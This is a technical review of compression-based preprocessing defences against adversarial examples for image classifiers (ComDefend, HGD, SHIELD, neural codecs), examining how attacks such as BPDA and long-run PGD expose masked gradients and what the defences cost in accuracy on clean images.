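Jia and colleagues expect a clean image and its adversarial version to produce nearly the same code, because the compressor has learned to withstand strong noise. But the noise is added after the compressor's last layer, so the compressor can withstand it by multiplying its outputs by a large number, which gives no protection against changes to the pixels. Suppose a feature has a value of 0.1 and the compressor multiplies it by 150. The output is 15, which becomes a bit of 1, and noise will almost never flip it. But an attacker who lowers the feature to −0.01 changes the output to −1.5, and the bit becomes 0. The attacker would need to change the feature by the same amount if there were no multiplication.

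A learned compressor may be easier to manipulate than rounding. When Guo and colleagues rounded each colour value separately, an attacker could change the input to each rounding step by no more than ε. In ComDefend, after nine layers of 3 × 3 filters, each bit depends on an area of 19 × 19 pixels, or 1,083 colour values, and an attacker can push each value in whichever direction helps flip the bit. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of small changes in classifiers. ComDefend's compression is also fairly mild. Rounding each colour value to 3 bits compresses more, to 9 bits per pixel, and BPDA still defeated that defence.

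Adding noise to the pixels during training would penalise a system for magnifying perturbations, but only on average. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so random noise has, on average, 1/3,072 of its squared size in any one pattern. If a system magnified one pattern tenfold and removed all others, the remaining squared error would average 100/3,072, or about 3%, of the noise's squared size. The system would be an excellent denoiser by this measure, but an attacker who used only the magnified pattern would get a perturbation ten times larger at the output.

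### Did the attacks pass through ComDefend?

The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD without a random starting point. Jia and colleagues used an L2 distance for C&W.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Classifier trained on FGSM examples | 91% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
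| Classifier trained on BIM examples | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% |
| ComDefend, ordinary classifier | 91% | 84% | 41% | 88% | 87% |
| ComDefend, classifier trained on reconstructed images | 92% | 89% | 47% | 90% | 90% |

Jia and colleagues do not state whether the attackers computed gradients through ComDefend, but their results suggest that the attacks targeted the classifier alone. They describe passing clean and adversarial images through ComDefend before classification, and their graph compares accuracy on adversarial images with and without the defence, apparently using the same images for both. C&W searches for whatever perturbation is needed to change the label, so a working attack on ComDefend and the classifier together should have succeeded on nearly every image, but accuracy with an ordinary classifier was 87%, four points below clean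 accuracy.

The adversarially trained classifiers seem to have been tested with a stronger attack than ComDefend was. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples lost little accuracy to adversarial examples made on another model, so the 32% accuracy in the table suggests that Jia and colleagues attacked these classifiers directly. If they did, but ran no attack through ComDefend, then ComDefend's higher accuracy of 41% doesn't show that it is more robust than adversarial training.

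An attacker who knew about ComDefend could differentiate through all 18 convolutional layers and would need BPDA only to approximate the gradient of the rounding step. The obvious approximation is a sigmoid, whose slope is 0.25 at zero but only about 0.0000003 at a value of 15, so the gradient would reach the pixels almost entirely through the few bits close to changing. Training with noise could therefore mask the gradients by accident, and a tester should use a gentler curve on the backward pass.

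### A disputed account of ComDefend's training

Ferrari and colleagues write that ComDefend is extremely robust when its training set includes adversarial images, and somewhat weaker when it trains only on clean images. This would be direct evidence of what clean-only training loses, but the *ComDefend* preprint describes no version in which the compressor or the restorer learns from adversarial images. It presents training without adversarial examples as an advantage because it saves computation. The abstract of the 2019 conference version by Jia and colleagues describes the same two networks and does not mention adversarial training images.

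The preprint compares two ways of using ComDefend. In one, the classifier is trained on ordinary images and receives reconstructed images only at test time. In the other, it is also trained on reconstructed images, all made from clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Both use the same compressor and restorer.

| BIM budget | Classifier trained on ordinary images | Classifier trained on reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|
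| 2/255 | 78% | 84% |
| 8/255 | 41% | 47% |
| 16/255 | 34% | 40% |

(The preprint's running text gives 31% for both settings at the largest budget, which does not match its own table.)

The layout of the results may explain the confusion. Jia and colleagues list the second version under "In training time", alongside classifiers that were trained on adversarial examples, so a reader could easily conclude that ComDefend had used them too.

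Retraining the classifier raised accuracy by six percentage points at every budget and by one point on clean images. The gain probably comes from the classifier adapting to the restorer's output. But Jia and colleagues do not report whether they made new adversarial examples against the retrained classifier. If they reused examples made against the ordinary one, part of the gain could come from attacking the wrong model. Either way, the comparison does not test the effect of training a restorer on adversarial images.

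Ferrari and colleagues also describe ComDefend's compressor as applying stronger compression to "malicious features", but its training loss only rewards accurate reconstruction and short codes on clean images, so nothing in it could identify such features. They compare ComDefend's fall from 77.0% to 61.0% under C&W with a fall from 98.8% to 97.4% for *(Compress and Restore)N*, but the two tests used different classifiers, and only the second excluded images that the undefended classifier got wrong. Ferrari and colleagues also gave their attacker the restorer's gradients, which the attackers in *ComDefend* probably did not have.

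### ComDefend against black-box attackers

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested ComDefend and eight other defences against attackers who had no access to the defended system's parameters. When they put the released ComDefend networks in front of their own classifiers, clean accuracy fell from 92.78% to about 88% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at about 93% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing.

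The simplest attacker tested trains a separate classifier on the original training data, makes adversarial examples against it, and hopes they also fool the defended system. This attacker never queries that system and needs no knowledge of the defence. One of the attacks, MIM, adds momentum to BIM, so each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker accepts any wrong label.

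| Attack on the separate classifier | No defence | ComDefend |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.3% | 52.1% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 48.6% |
| PGD | 45.5% | 49.8% |
| MIM | 38.4% | 36.4% |
| C&W | 92.3% | 86.9% |

ComDefend raised accuracy by three to eight points against three of the attacks and slightly lowered it against MIM, the most effective attack. C&W's perturbations hardly transferred, so most of the errors in that row probably come from ComDefend's effect on the images.

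In the *ComDefend* preprint, the defence raised accuracy under BIM from 0% to 41%. Those perturbations were probably fitted closely to one classifier, and even a mild change to the image may make such perturbations ineffective. Perturbations that transfer between classifiers have to be less specific, which may help them survive compression and restoration. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies used different classifiers and attack settings. If it is correct, ComDefend's large gains came more from the fragility of the attacks than from thorough removal of the perturbations.

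A second attacker can submit images to the defended system, see the labels it returns, and use them to train an imitation of the whole system, including ComDefend. After each round of training, the attacker changes every image slightly in the direction that most affects the imitation's output, has the defended system label the new images, and trains again. Mahmood and colleagues ran four rounds and varied the share of the original training data that the attacker started with.

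Against a weak attacker with 1% of the data, ComDefend raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under MIM from 79.3%, the undefended classifier's score, to 90.2%. Across the full range of attackers, however, Mahmood and colleagues describe ComDefend on CIFAR-10 as very close to no defence, and sometimes slightly worse. On Fashion-MNIST it added 8.84 percentage points on average. They suggest that this modest gain may come from the extra layers, since adversarial examples transfer less easily to more complex networks. If so, a deeper classifier might provide the same benefit without compression.

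*Feature Distillation*, the modified JPEG, did no better. Mahmood and colleagues adjusted its step sizes for CIFAR-10, but it still reduced accuracy on clean images to about 71%. It improved accuracy by 13.8 points against the attacker with all the training data, and otherwise performed about as well as no defence, or worse. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset.

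Mahmood and colleagues classify the original tests of ComDefend as white-box. That label fits the attackers' knowledge of the classifier, but may not fit their knowledge of the defence. A black-box attack does not need gradients through ComDefend, so masked gradients cannot explain why the defence holds up against one. But a black-box attack is not the strongest available test, and an attacker with full access to the networks should do at least as well.

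### A denoiser trained on adversarial images

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2018), by Liao, Liang and colleagues, instead trains a network, known as HGD, to remove perturbations from adversarial images. The method won first place in a defence competition at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. According to Jia and colleagues, HGD's training set contained 210,000 clean and adversarial images.

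HGD also uses a different loss. An ordinary denoiser compares its output with the clean image pixel by pixel. HGD compares the classifier's response to the two images, so for a clean image x and its adversarial version x′ it minimises:

average difference between f(r(x′)) and f(x)

Here r is the denoiser, and there is no separate compressor. The loss needs no human labels, because the classifier's response to the clean image is the target.

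Liao and colleagues adopted this loss because small remnants of a perturbation can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers, an effect they call error amplification. Pixel error is misleading even without such growth. In the linear model from the first section, an aligned perturbation of 8 levels moved the sum by about 47. If a denoiser reduces that perturbation to 1 level, the squared pixel error falls by 98%, but the sum still moves by 5.9, about 50 times as far as random noise at the full 8 levels would typically move it. A denoiser trained on adversarial images can therefore achieve a very low pixel error and still fail to protect the classifier.

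Jia and colleagues compared ComDefend with HGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| HGD | 54% | 51% | 36% | 52% | 51% |
| ComDefend | 67% | 56% | 12% | 53% | 54% |

Under BIM, HGD was three times as accurate as ComDefend, even though its accuracy on clean images was much lower (54% versus 67%). The attack cut HGD's accuracy by a third and ComDefend's by more than four fifths. ComDefend scored slightly higher against the other three attacks, but mainly because its clean accuracy was higher to begin with.

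This result is consistent with clean-only training having a real drawback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because the two defences also differ in architecture and loss function. ComDefend was trained on 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, which may explain why it lowered clean accuracy by nine points on ImageNet and only one on CIFAR-10. HGD's denoiser learns from the responses of a particular network, so it may have been poorly matched to this classifier. Liao and colleagues report that it can protect other classifiers, but a 22-point drop in accuracy on clean images suggests that it did not transfer well here.

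HGD, which was trained on adversarial images, also appears vulnerable to Nattack, a score-based attack that queries the complete system. Ferrari and colleagues cite earlier results in which Nattack, at 8/255, reduced the accuracy of a defence they list as "Denoiser", apparently HGD, from 79.1% to 4.5%. In their own test, *(Compress and Restore)N*, trained only on clean images, resisted Nattack far better, although its random choices may have disrupted the attack's search.

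Ferrari and colleagues also mention a defence by Mustafa and colleagues that uses a super-resolution network, which enlarges images and adds detail. They say its training data included adversarial images, and for that reason they do not compare it with their own method. Given the mismatch over ComDefend, their description needs checking against the original paper before it is used as evidence about adversarial training.

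### Which adversarial examples should a restorer learn from?

HGD was trained on a fixed set of adversarial images made against classifiers alone. An attacker who knows about the denoiser will look for perturbations that survive it, and such a set need not include these. Computing the maximum in the adversarial training objective requires new attacks on the current restorer at every step, whereas a restorer trained on a fixed set only learns to undo old attacks.

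On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on FGSM examples was 91% accurate both on clean images and under FGSM, but only 7% accurate under BIM. A restorer trained on examples of one weak attack could likewise fit that attack too closely and fail under others. This supports Ferrari and colleagues' decision to train only on clean images, at least when the alternative is a narrow collection of adversarial images.

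Clean-only training also has practical advantages. The GANs in *(Compress and Restore)N* needed no class labels for training, and the same GANs protected three different classifiers. Training against the complete system would give up much of this independence from labels and classifiers. If each attack took seven steps, as in some of Mądry's experiments, every training step would need about eight forward-backward passes through the pipeline instead of one. A pipeline with JPEG would also need a differentiable approximation of rounding throughout training.

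Training the restorer on adversarial images would be close to ordinary adversarial training. The restorer and classifier together form one network, and the developer would be training its first part while keeping the rest fixed. This might therefore lower accuracy on clean images, as adversarial training of a classifier does. The restorer could also come to depend on the classifier used in training, so a company that replaced its classifier would have to retrain the restorer.

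A researcher could directly measure what clean-only training loses by training four restorers with the same compressor, architecture and loss, changing only the training images. The first would learn from clean images, the second from a fixed set of adversarial examples, the third from adversarial examples regenerated during training to attack the complete system, and the fourth from images with random perturbations of the same size. The fourth is needed because some of the benefit of training on adversarial examples might come from exposure to altered images of any kind. The researcher would then test each restorer against an attack designed for it.

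## What does preprocessing cost on ordinary images?

A preprocessing defence also changes clean images, so the classifier usually gets more of them wrong. Räber and colleagues describe two causes of these extra errors. Strong compression destroys details that any classifier would need. It also leaves artefacts that make an image unlike those the classifier was trained on, so the classifier may fail even where those details survive.

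Preprocessing can lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by discarding information or by making the images look unlike its training data. Retraining on the processed images mainly helps with the second problem. For example, swapping the red and blue channels of every photograph is reversible, so it destroys no information. An ordinary classifier would make more mistakes on the recoloured photographs, but retraining it on them should repair nearly all the damage. Retraining would hardly help if every photograph were shrunk to a single pixel, because almost all the information would be gone. JPEG compression falls somewhere between these extremes.

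Three measurements on clean images give a rough way to separate the causes. Let A be an ordinary classifier's accuracy on unprocessed images, B its accuracy on preprocessed images, and C the accuracy on preprocessed images of a classifier retrained on them. Then:

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

Retraining repairs C − B of the loss, and A − C remains. A − C overstates the information lost if the retraining was poor, and understates it if the retrained classifier had other advantages, such as longer training.

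Liu and colleagues trained a MobileNet classifier on ImageNet pictures saved at JPEG quality 100. Its clean accuracy fell by about eight percentage points when they tested it at quality 50. They explain that the network had learned to use fine patterns that stronger compression removes. A network trained without those patterns could learn to rely more on the features that remain.

### Retraining on transformed images

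Guo and colleagues first applied their transformations to the inputs of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, which correctly labels about 76% of clean ImageNet images without them. Image quilting severely reduced this accuracy. On adversarial images made against the same network, quilting and total variation minimisation each gave 30–40% accuracy, and averaging the predictions for 30 random crops gave 40–60%. They suspected that crops did better partly because the network's training included randomly cropped images but no quilted ones.

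New networks can also be trained on transformed images. A ResNet-50 trained on quilted images correctly labelled 70.1% of clean images and 64–66% of adversarial images with an average normalised L2 distance of 0.06. Retraining cannot restore the detail that quilting removes, so much of the original network's difficulty with quilted images must have come from not having been trained on them.

About six points of clean accuracy remained lost. Inception-v4, a larger network, reached 73.0% on quilted images, roughly seven points below the 80.2% that *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) reports for it on unprocessed images. The similar losses suggest that quilting removes some detail that both networks need, although the two Inception-v4 figures come from different research groups.

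These figures overstate how much retraining helped against attacks, because the adversarial images still targeted the original network. When Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks instead, accuracy fell to 31–40% with quilting and 31–48% with total variation minimisation, even though the attacker didn't know about the transformations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reported that attackers who knew about them reduced accuracy to 0%.

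### Training over several JPEG qualities

Das and colleagues retrained a ResNet-v2 50 classifier on JPEG images, which they call "vaccinating" it. Their defence, SHIELD, uses four copies of the classifier, each retrained at a different quality factor (20, 40, 60 or 80). SHIELD compresses each 8 × 8 block of an incoming image at one of these four quality factors, chosen at random, and the copies vote on the label.

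On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the original network's clean accuracy was 75.6%. Compressing the images with JPEG at quality 20 first reduced this to 67.7%, and using SHIELD reduced it to 72.1%. Das and colleagues also made adversarial images against the original network with BIM, letting each pixel value change by up to 4 levels. Accuracy on these was 7.5% without a defence, 62.4% with JPEG at quality 20 and 65.6% with SHIELD. With FGSM and the same pixel limit, accuracy was 18.4%, 55.8% and 59.3%, respectively.

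Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, found that SHIELD's published code also cropped every test image to its centre. The attacks had not allowed for this cropping, which accounted for a significant part of SHIELD's reported robustness. Without the cropping, clean accuracy on a sample of 1,000 validation images was 63.3%.

Cornelius and colleagues also trained the four networks from scratch on compressed images, instead of adapting an existing network. This raised clean accuracy by nearly 14 points, to 77.0%. Both versions received images compressed in the same way, so information lost in compression cannot explain the difference. Adapting the existing network had either left much of the mismatch in place or introduced new errors. A defender who measures A − C after quick retraining could therefore blame compression for errors that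 better training would remove.

Neither version withstood an attacker who knew about the defence. Cornelius and colleagues ran PGD through a differentiable JPEG, averaging over all four networks and all four quality factors. At a perturbation size of 16/255, accuracy was 1.7% for the adapted networks and 2.2% for those trained from scratch.

In *Countering Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Gao compress images with their own table of step sizes, add Gaussian noise, and adapt a network in stages from quality 90 down to quality 30. Each adapted network did best at about the quality it had trained on, and the one adapted to quality 50 did badly on uncompressed images. The final defence therefore averages the confidence of five networks, including the original.

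The ResNet-v2 50 classified 65.4% of clean images correctly without preprocessing, 60.5% with JPEG compression at quality 75, and 66.5% with the full method. Under BIM with a perturbation limit of 4 levels, the corresponding figures were 9.5%, 50.0% and 64.8%. Under FGSM, they were 14.4%, 29.4% and 43.1%.

The small gain on clean images could hide a loss from compression, because the comparison is between five networks, four of them with extra training, and one network without it. Averaging several networks often improves accuracy by itself. Five ordinary networks with the same amount of training would be a fairer baseline. Oddly, the defended system was more accurate under a BIM attack with a budget of 2 levels (68.0%) than on clean images. This result is weak evidence of robustness because the attack raised accuracy instead of lowering it.

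Zhang and Gao also report 60% accuracy under BPDA for an Inception-v4 version, which matched the undefended network's 78% accuracy on clean images. They argue that an attacker could hardly find one differentiable stand-in for five different kinds of preprocessing. But the attack on SHIELD needed no single stand-in, because it averaged the gradients computed through every combination of network and quality factor.

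Voting also adds computing time for every image, attacked or not. SHIELD runs four classifiers per image, and Zhang and Gao run five. Letting eight retrained networks each vote at eight quality factors raised clean accuracy from SHIELD's 72.1% to 73.9%, but required 64 votes per image. JPEG compression itself is fast. Das and colleagues compressed 50,000 images at quality 80 in 107 seconds on a desktop computer, or about 2 milliseconds each, while total variation denoising took at least 22 times as long.

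### Clean accuracy on selected images

*(Compress and Restore)N* restores the images instead of retraining the classifier, and Ferrari and colleagues report 98.8% clean accuracy for it. They measured this only on images that the undefended classifier already labelled correctly. That is reasonable for studying attacks, since an attack on a misclassified image succeeds by definition, but it means the clean accuracy excludes images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

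To convert such a figure, let a be the undefended classifier's accuracy on the full validation set. Let r be the share of its correct labels that stay correct with the defence, and w the share of its mistakes that the defence happens to fix. Then:

accuracy on the full set = a · r + (1 − a) · w

For ResNet-50, a = 0.76 (from Guo and colleagues) and r = 0.988 (from Ferrari and colleagues). If the 1,000 selected images are typical of those the classifier gets right, and the defence fixes no mistakes (w = 0), accuracy on the full set is 0.76 × 0.988 = 0.751, 0.9 percentage points below the undefended classifier. If the defence fixed 5% of the mistakes, accuracy would be 76.3%, slightly higher than with no defence. A test on the selected images cannot detect such corrections, because it includes only images the classifier already gets right.

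However, the selected images may not be typical. Ferrari and colleagues found that JPEG at quality 40 left 99.4% of them correctly labelled. On the full validation set, Das and colleagues found that the same quality factor lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.5%. At most 94.6% of the correct labels therefore survived (71.48 ÷ 75.59), and fewer if JPEG also corrected some mistakes. That loss of at least 5.4% is nine times the 0.6% on the selected images, too large a difference to explain by chance in a sample of 1,000. But the two groups used different versions of ResNet-50 and may have prepared the images differently. Until somebody tests *(Compress and Restore)N* on the full set, 75% is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

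All the figures below are for ImageNet validation images.

| Source | Classifier | Image selection | Preprocessing | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, retrained | None | Total variation minimisation | 76% | 66.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, retrained | None | Image quilting | 76% | 70.1% |
| Das and colleagues | ResNet-v2 50, original | None | JPEG, quality 40 | 75.6% | 71.5% |
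| Das and colleagues | ResNet-v2 50, original | None | JPEG, quality 20 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| Das and colleagues | ResNet-v2 50, four retrained copies | None | SHIELD | 75.6% | 72.1% |
| Zhang and Gao | ResNet-v2 50, original | None | JPEG, quality 75 | 65.4% | 60.5% |
| Zhang and Gao | ResNet-v2 50, original and four retrained copies | None | Modified JPEG | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| Ferrari and colleagues | ResNet-50, original | Only images it labels correctly | JPEG, quality 40 | 100% | 99.4% |
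| Ferrari and colleagues | ResNet-50, original | Only images it labels correctly | *(Compress and Restore)N* | 100% | 98.8% |

Differences within a row are more reliable than differences between rows. Das and colleagues used the same network as Zhang and Gao, ResNet-v2 50, yet the two undefended versions differ by ten points.

### When does the loss outweigh the gain?

Most deployed classifiers probably receive far more ordinary images than adversarial ones, so a small loss of accuracy on clean images can cause more mistakes than a large gain under attack prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of images are attacked and that SHIELD performs as Das and colleagues reported under BIM. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are adversarial, and SHIELD labels about 58 more of them correctly than the undefended classifier. But its accuracy on the other 9,900 is 3.48 percentage points lower, which adds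 about 345 mistakes. The defended system therefore makes nearly 290 more mistakes in total.

More generally, let p be the share of images that are attacked, L the loss of clean accuracy and G the gain in accuracy under attack. The defence reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

p > L / (L + G)

SHIELD loses 3.48 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 58.14 on attacked ones, so it reduces total mistakes only if more than 5.6% of images are attacked (3.48 / (3.48 + 58.14)). If only 1% were attacked, the same gain would not make up for a clean loss above 0.59 points. Even JPEG at quality 100, the mildest setting Das and colleagues tested, lost 0.64 points on clean images and gained 45 under attack. At the same 1% attack rate, it would add about 63 mistakes per 10,000 images and prevent 45.

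The converted figures for *(Compress and Restore)N* look better. The clean loss is 0.9 points, and the 86.5% accuracy under BPDA at 8/255 becomes about 66% on the full set. If the undefended classifier gets no attacked images right, the threshold attack rate is about 1.4%. By the same formula, Zhang and Gao's method raises overall accuracy at any attack rate if the owner's only alternative is a single network without extra training.

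Counting mistakes gives each one the same weight, but some may do more harm than others. At an attack rate of 1%, SHIELD would be worthwhile if a successful attack did at least six times as much harm as an ordinary mistake (345 ÷ 58). A filter for banned pictures might meet that condition, since its attackers choose which images get through, but a program that sorts holiday photographs probably would not.

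These thresholds also depend on what the attacker knows, because G shrinks when the attacker adapts. Against the informed attack that left SHIELD with 1.7% accuracy, the gain is at most 1.7 points. With the clean loss that Das and colleagues measured, about two thirds of all images would have to be adversarial before SHIELD reduced the number of mistakes.

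## Do more realistic reconstructions resist attack better?

Neural codecs can fill in plausible texture where strong JPEG compression would leave artefacts. In 2025, Räber and colleagues tested several of these codecs as a preprocessing step for ImageNet classifiers and concluded that realistic reconstructions are much harder to attack.

### How neural codecs learn realism

The encoder E of a neural codec turns an image x into a grid of numbers and rounds each to a whole number, giving ŷ. The decoder G rebuilds an image x̂ from ŷ. In a defence, E acts as the compressor and G as the restorer. Another network, the entropy model, predicts how probable each whole number is, so that the codec can give more probable numbers shorter codes. A number with a predicted probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10.

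Räber and colleagues summarise the training loss as:

loss = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

The rate is the estimated number of bits. The other two terms come from Blau and Michaeli's trade-off, so realism increases as the distribution of reconstructions approaches that of natural images. When β is 0, a codec trained on squared error tends to produce blurry reconstructions, and a larger β favours sharp texture.

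Since nobody can compute the distance between two distributions of images exactly, codecs estimate it with a discriminator D, as a GAN does. Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator*, introduced a codec known as MRIC, which minimises the average of:

λ′ · r(ŷ) + d(x, x̂) + β · [ −log D(ŷ, x̂) + C · LPIPS(x, x̂) ]

Here r(ŷ) is the rate and d is a scaled squared error. D(ŷ, x̂) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x̂ is an original photograph. Its negative logarithm is close to 0 when that probability is near 1, and 4.6 when it is 1%. LPIPS measures how differently a trained network responds to the original image and x̂, and C sets its weight.

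During training, β takes random values between 0 and 5.12. A small network converts β into values that the decoder adds to the outputs of its convolutional layers. The encoder doesn't receive β, so the same compressed file can give a blurry or a sharp reconstruction. For one picture stored in 2,345 bytes, raising β from 0 to 2.56 made the reconstruction much sharper but increased its squared error by about 29%.

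*Controlling Rate, Distortion, and Realism* (Iwai, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2024) introduced CRDR, a codec that adds a second control, the quality level q. This level selects a set of scaling factors in the encoder and decoder, so one network covers a range of file sizes. Iwai et al. trained CRDR for 2 million steps without a discriminator, then for 3 million steps with a loss that multiplies the LPIPS and discriminator terms by β, as in MRIC.

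With either codec, a tester can change β without changing anything else. At a given quality level, the low- and high-realism decoders receive the same ŷ for the same input, so the encoder has removed the same amount of the perturbation in both cases. Any difference in accuracy on that input must come from how the decoder reconstructs the image.

### The first comparison with JPEG

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber et al., April 2025) compares JPEG at quality 25 with two neural codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, on Imagenette. ELIC's training minimises distortion, while HiFiC's also uses a discriminator to increase realism. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) under ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

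| Codec | Bits per pixel | ResNet-50, unaware attacker | ResNet-50, informed attacker | ViT, unaware attacker | ViT, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.78 | 98.6% | 21.8% | 64.6% | 3.7% |
| ELIC | 0.14 | 98.0% | 32.1% | 97.1% | 23.0% |
| HiFiC | 0.15 | 96.3% | 21.6% | 98.4% | 10.0% |

They credited the neural codecs' advantage to human-aligned compression, which keeps what people notice and discards the rest. But the codecs also used less than a fifth as many bits as JPEG, and stronger JPEG compression closed much of the gap on the ViT. When an attacker unaware of the defence used BIM at 8/255, accuracy rose from 56.1% at JPEG quality 25 to 92.5% at quality 10.

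Against informed attackers, ELIC did better than HiFiC on both classifiers, the opposite of what we would expect if realism improved robustness. Classifiers can also be more robust without agreeing more closely with human perception. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with people and found no sign that the more robust ones agreed better with human judgements.

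### Low and high realism on ImageNet

*Keep It Real*, a workshop paper that the same group released in August 2025, returned to the question with more codecs and stronger attacks. Most of its tests used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, again with a ResNet-50 and a ViT. The attackers who knew about the codec used five methods:

- White-box PGD took ten steps using gradients through the codec and the classifier.
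- One form of BPDA used the identity as the codec's stand-in.
- Another form of BPDA used a network trained to imitate the codec, and took 100 steps.
- A fourth attack ignored the classifier and maximised the difference between the codec's input and output.
- For codecs with adjustable realism, a fifth attack ran the real defence forwards but took gradients at a different value of β.

The next table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the reported attacks. MRIC was tested only against white-box PGD and the attack that changes β.

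| Classifier | Codec | Realism | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Hyperprior | Low | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-50 | HiFiC | High | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% |
| ResNet-50 | MRIC | Low | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% |
| ResNet-50 | MRIC | High | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% |
| ResNet-50 | CRDR | Low | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% |
| ResNet-50 | CRDR | High | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% |
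| ViT | CRDR | Low | 52.24% | 14.44% | 6.98% |
| ViT | CRDR | High | 68.82% | 27.28% | 13.86% |

Raising β within MRIC or CRDR increased accuracy under attack in every case, roughly doubling it for CRDR. In a separate test, accuracy under attack kept rising with β but peaked at an intermediate level of distortion, because too little distortion preserved the perturbation and too much destroyed the object. The best level moved towards stronger compression as realism increased, presumably because a realistic decoder hides artefacts that would confuse the classifier.

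Comparisons between different codecs are less convincing. HiFiC adds a discriminator to an architecture like Hyperprior's, so Räber and colleagues treat Hyperprior and HiFiC as a low- and high-realism pair. But clean accuracy was 17 points lower with HiFiC, which suggests that it also discarded much more of the image. With ResNet-50, ELIC kept 16.43% accuracy at 4/255, more than HiFiC, and fell behind it only at larger budgets, although Räber and colleagues write that ELIC consistently does worse than the high-realism codecs. Low-realism MRIC also beat HiFiC at both budgets in the table.

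The theorem by Ohayon and colleagues implies that a deterministic restorer, such as CRDR, must become very sensitive to its input as its output approaches perfect realism. The gains from β are still compatible with this theorem if most of the details that change don't affect the label. For example, an attacker might alter the texture of a dog's fur without making the dog look like another animal.

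### Four hundred steps instead of ten

Ten steps of white-box PGD turned out to be far too few when Räber and colleagues ran the attack for longer on 5,000 images, with CRDR in front of ResNet-50.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
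| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At 8/255, the ten-step attack overstated the accuracy of high-realism CRDR almost fourfold. With more steps, the advantage of high realism also shrank, from 15.8 percentage points to 4.9. Accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, so 6.46% is probably not the minimum. Räber and colleagues used only ten steps of white-box PGD when they compared attack methods, so their lowest accuracy for high-realism CRDR at 4/255, 34.50%, is well above the accuracy left when the same attack runs for more steps.

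High realism also raised clean accuracy, from 46.14% to 62.02%, so some of the gain under attack could simply come from having more correct labels to begin with. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives the share of correct labels that survive 400 steps:

| Budget | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.5% | 59.5% |
| 4/255 | 16.6% | 31.0% |
| 8/255 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
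| 16/255 | 0.6% | 2.1% |

If the surviving share had stayed the same, high realism would have raised accuracy at 4/255 from 7.68% to only 10.3%. Accuracy rose to 19.22%, so by this measure higher clean accuracy accounts for less than a quarter of the gain.

The division cannot rule out a subtler link with clean accuracy. Blurry, low-realism images are unlike the photographs ResNet-50 learned from. This may push some clean images over a decision boundary, causing errors, and leave many others so close to one that a small perturbation is enough to misclassify them. A realistic decoder would then help because its images are more like this classifier's training photographs. Since both decoders work from the same ŷ for a given input, this explanation is at least as plausible as the idea that realistic detail obscures the perturbation.

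A tester could separate the two explanations by retraining the classifier on low-realism reconstructions. If it then became as robust as the high-realism system, that system's advantage would come from its reconstructions' closer match to the training images. If a gap remained, realistic detail would probably be providing some protection itself.

Even the better version of CRDR, the high-realism one, lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by about 18.6 points, from 80.64% without a codec. If every attack at 4/255 fools the undefended classifier and CRDR keeps 19.22% accuracy under those attacks, then by the formula in the previous section, CRDR reduces total mistakes only when at least about half of all images are adversarial. It also makes classification about four times slower.

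### How Hyperprior appeared robust

The Hyperprior codec shows how misleading white-box PGD can be. Its training has no realism term, and it lowers clean accuracy by only about two points. With ResNet-50 at 4/255, different attacks gave very different results:

| Attack | Accuracy with Hyperprior |
|---|---|
| None | 78.73% |
| White-box PGD through the codec | 78.84% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76% |
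| BPDA with the identity | 10.94% |
| BPDA with the imitating network | 0.98% |

An attacker who ignored the codec did far better than one who differentiated through it, which is a standard warning sign of masked gradients. More computation didn't help the white-box attack. After 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 images, accuracy was 78.92% with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 77.84% with 16/255.

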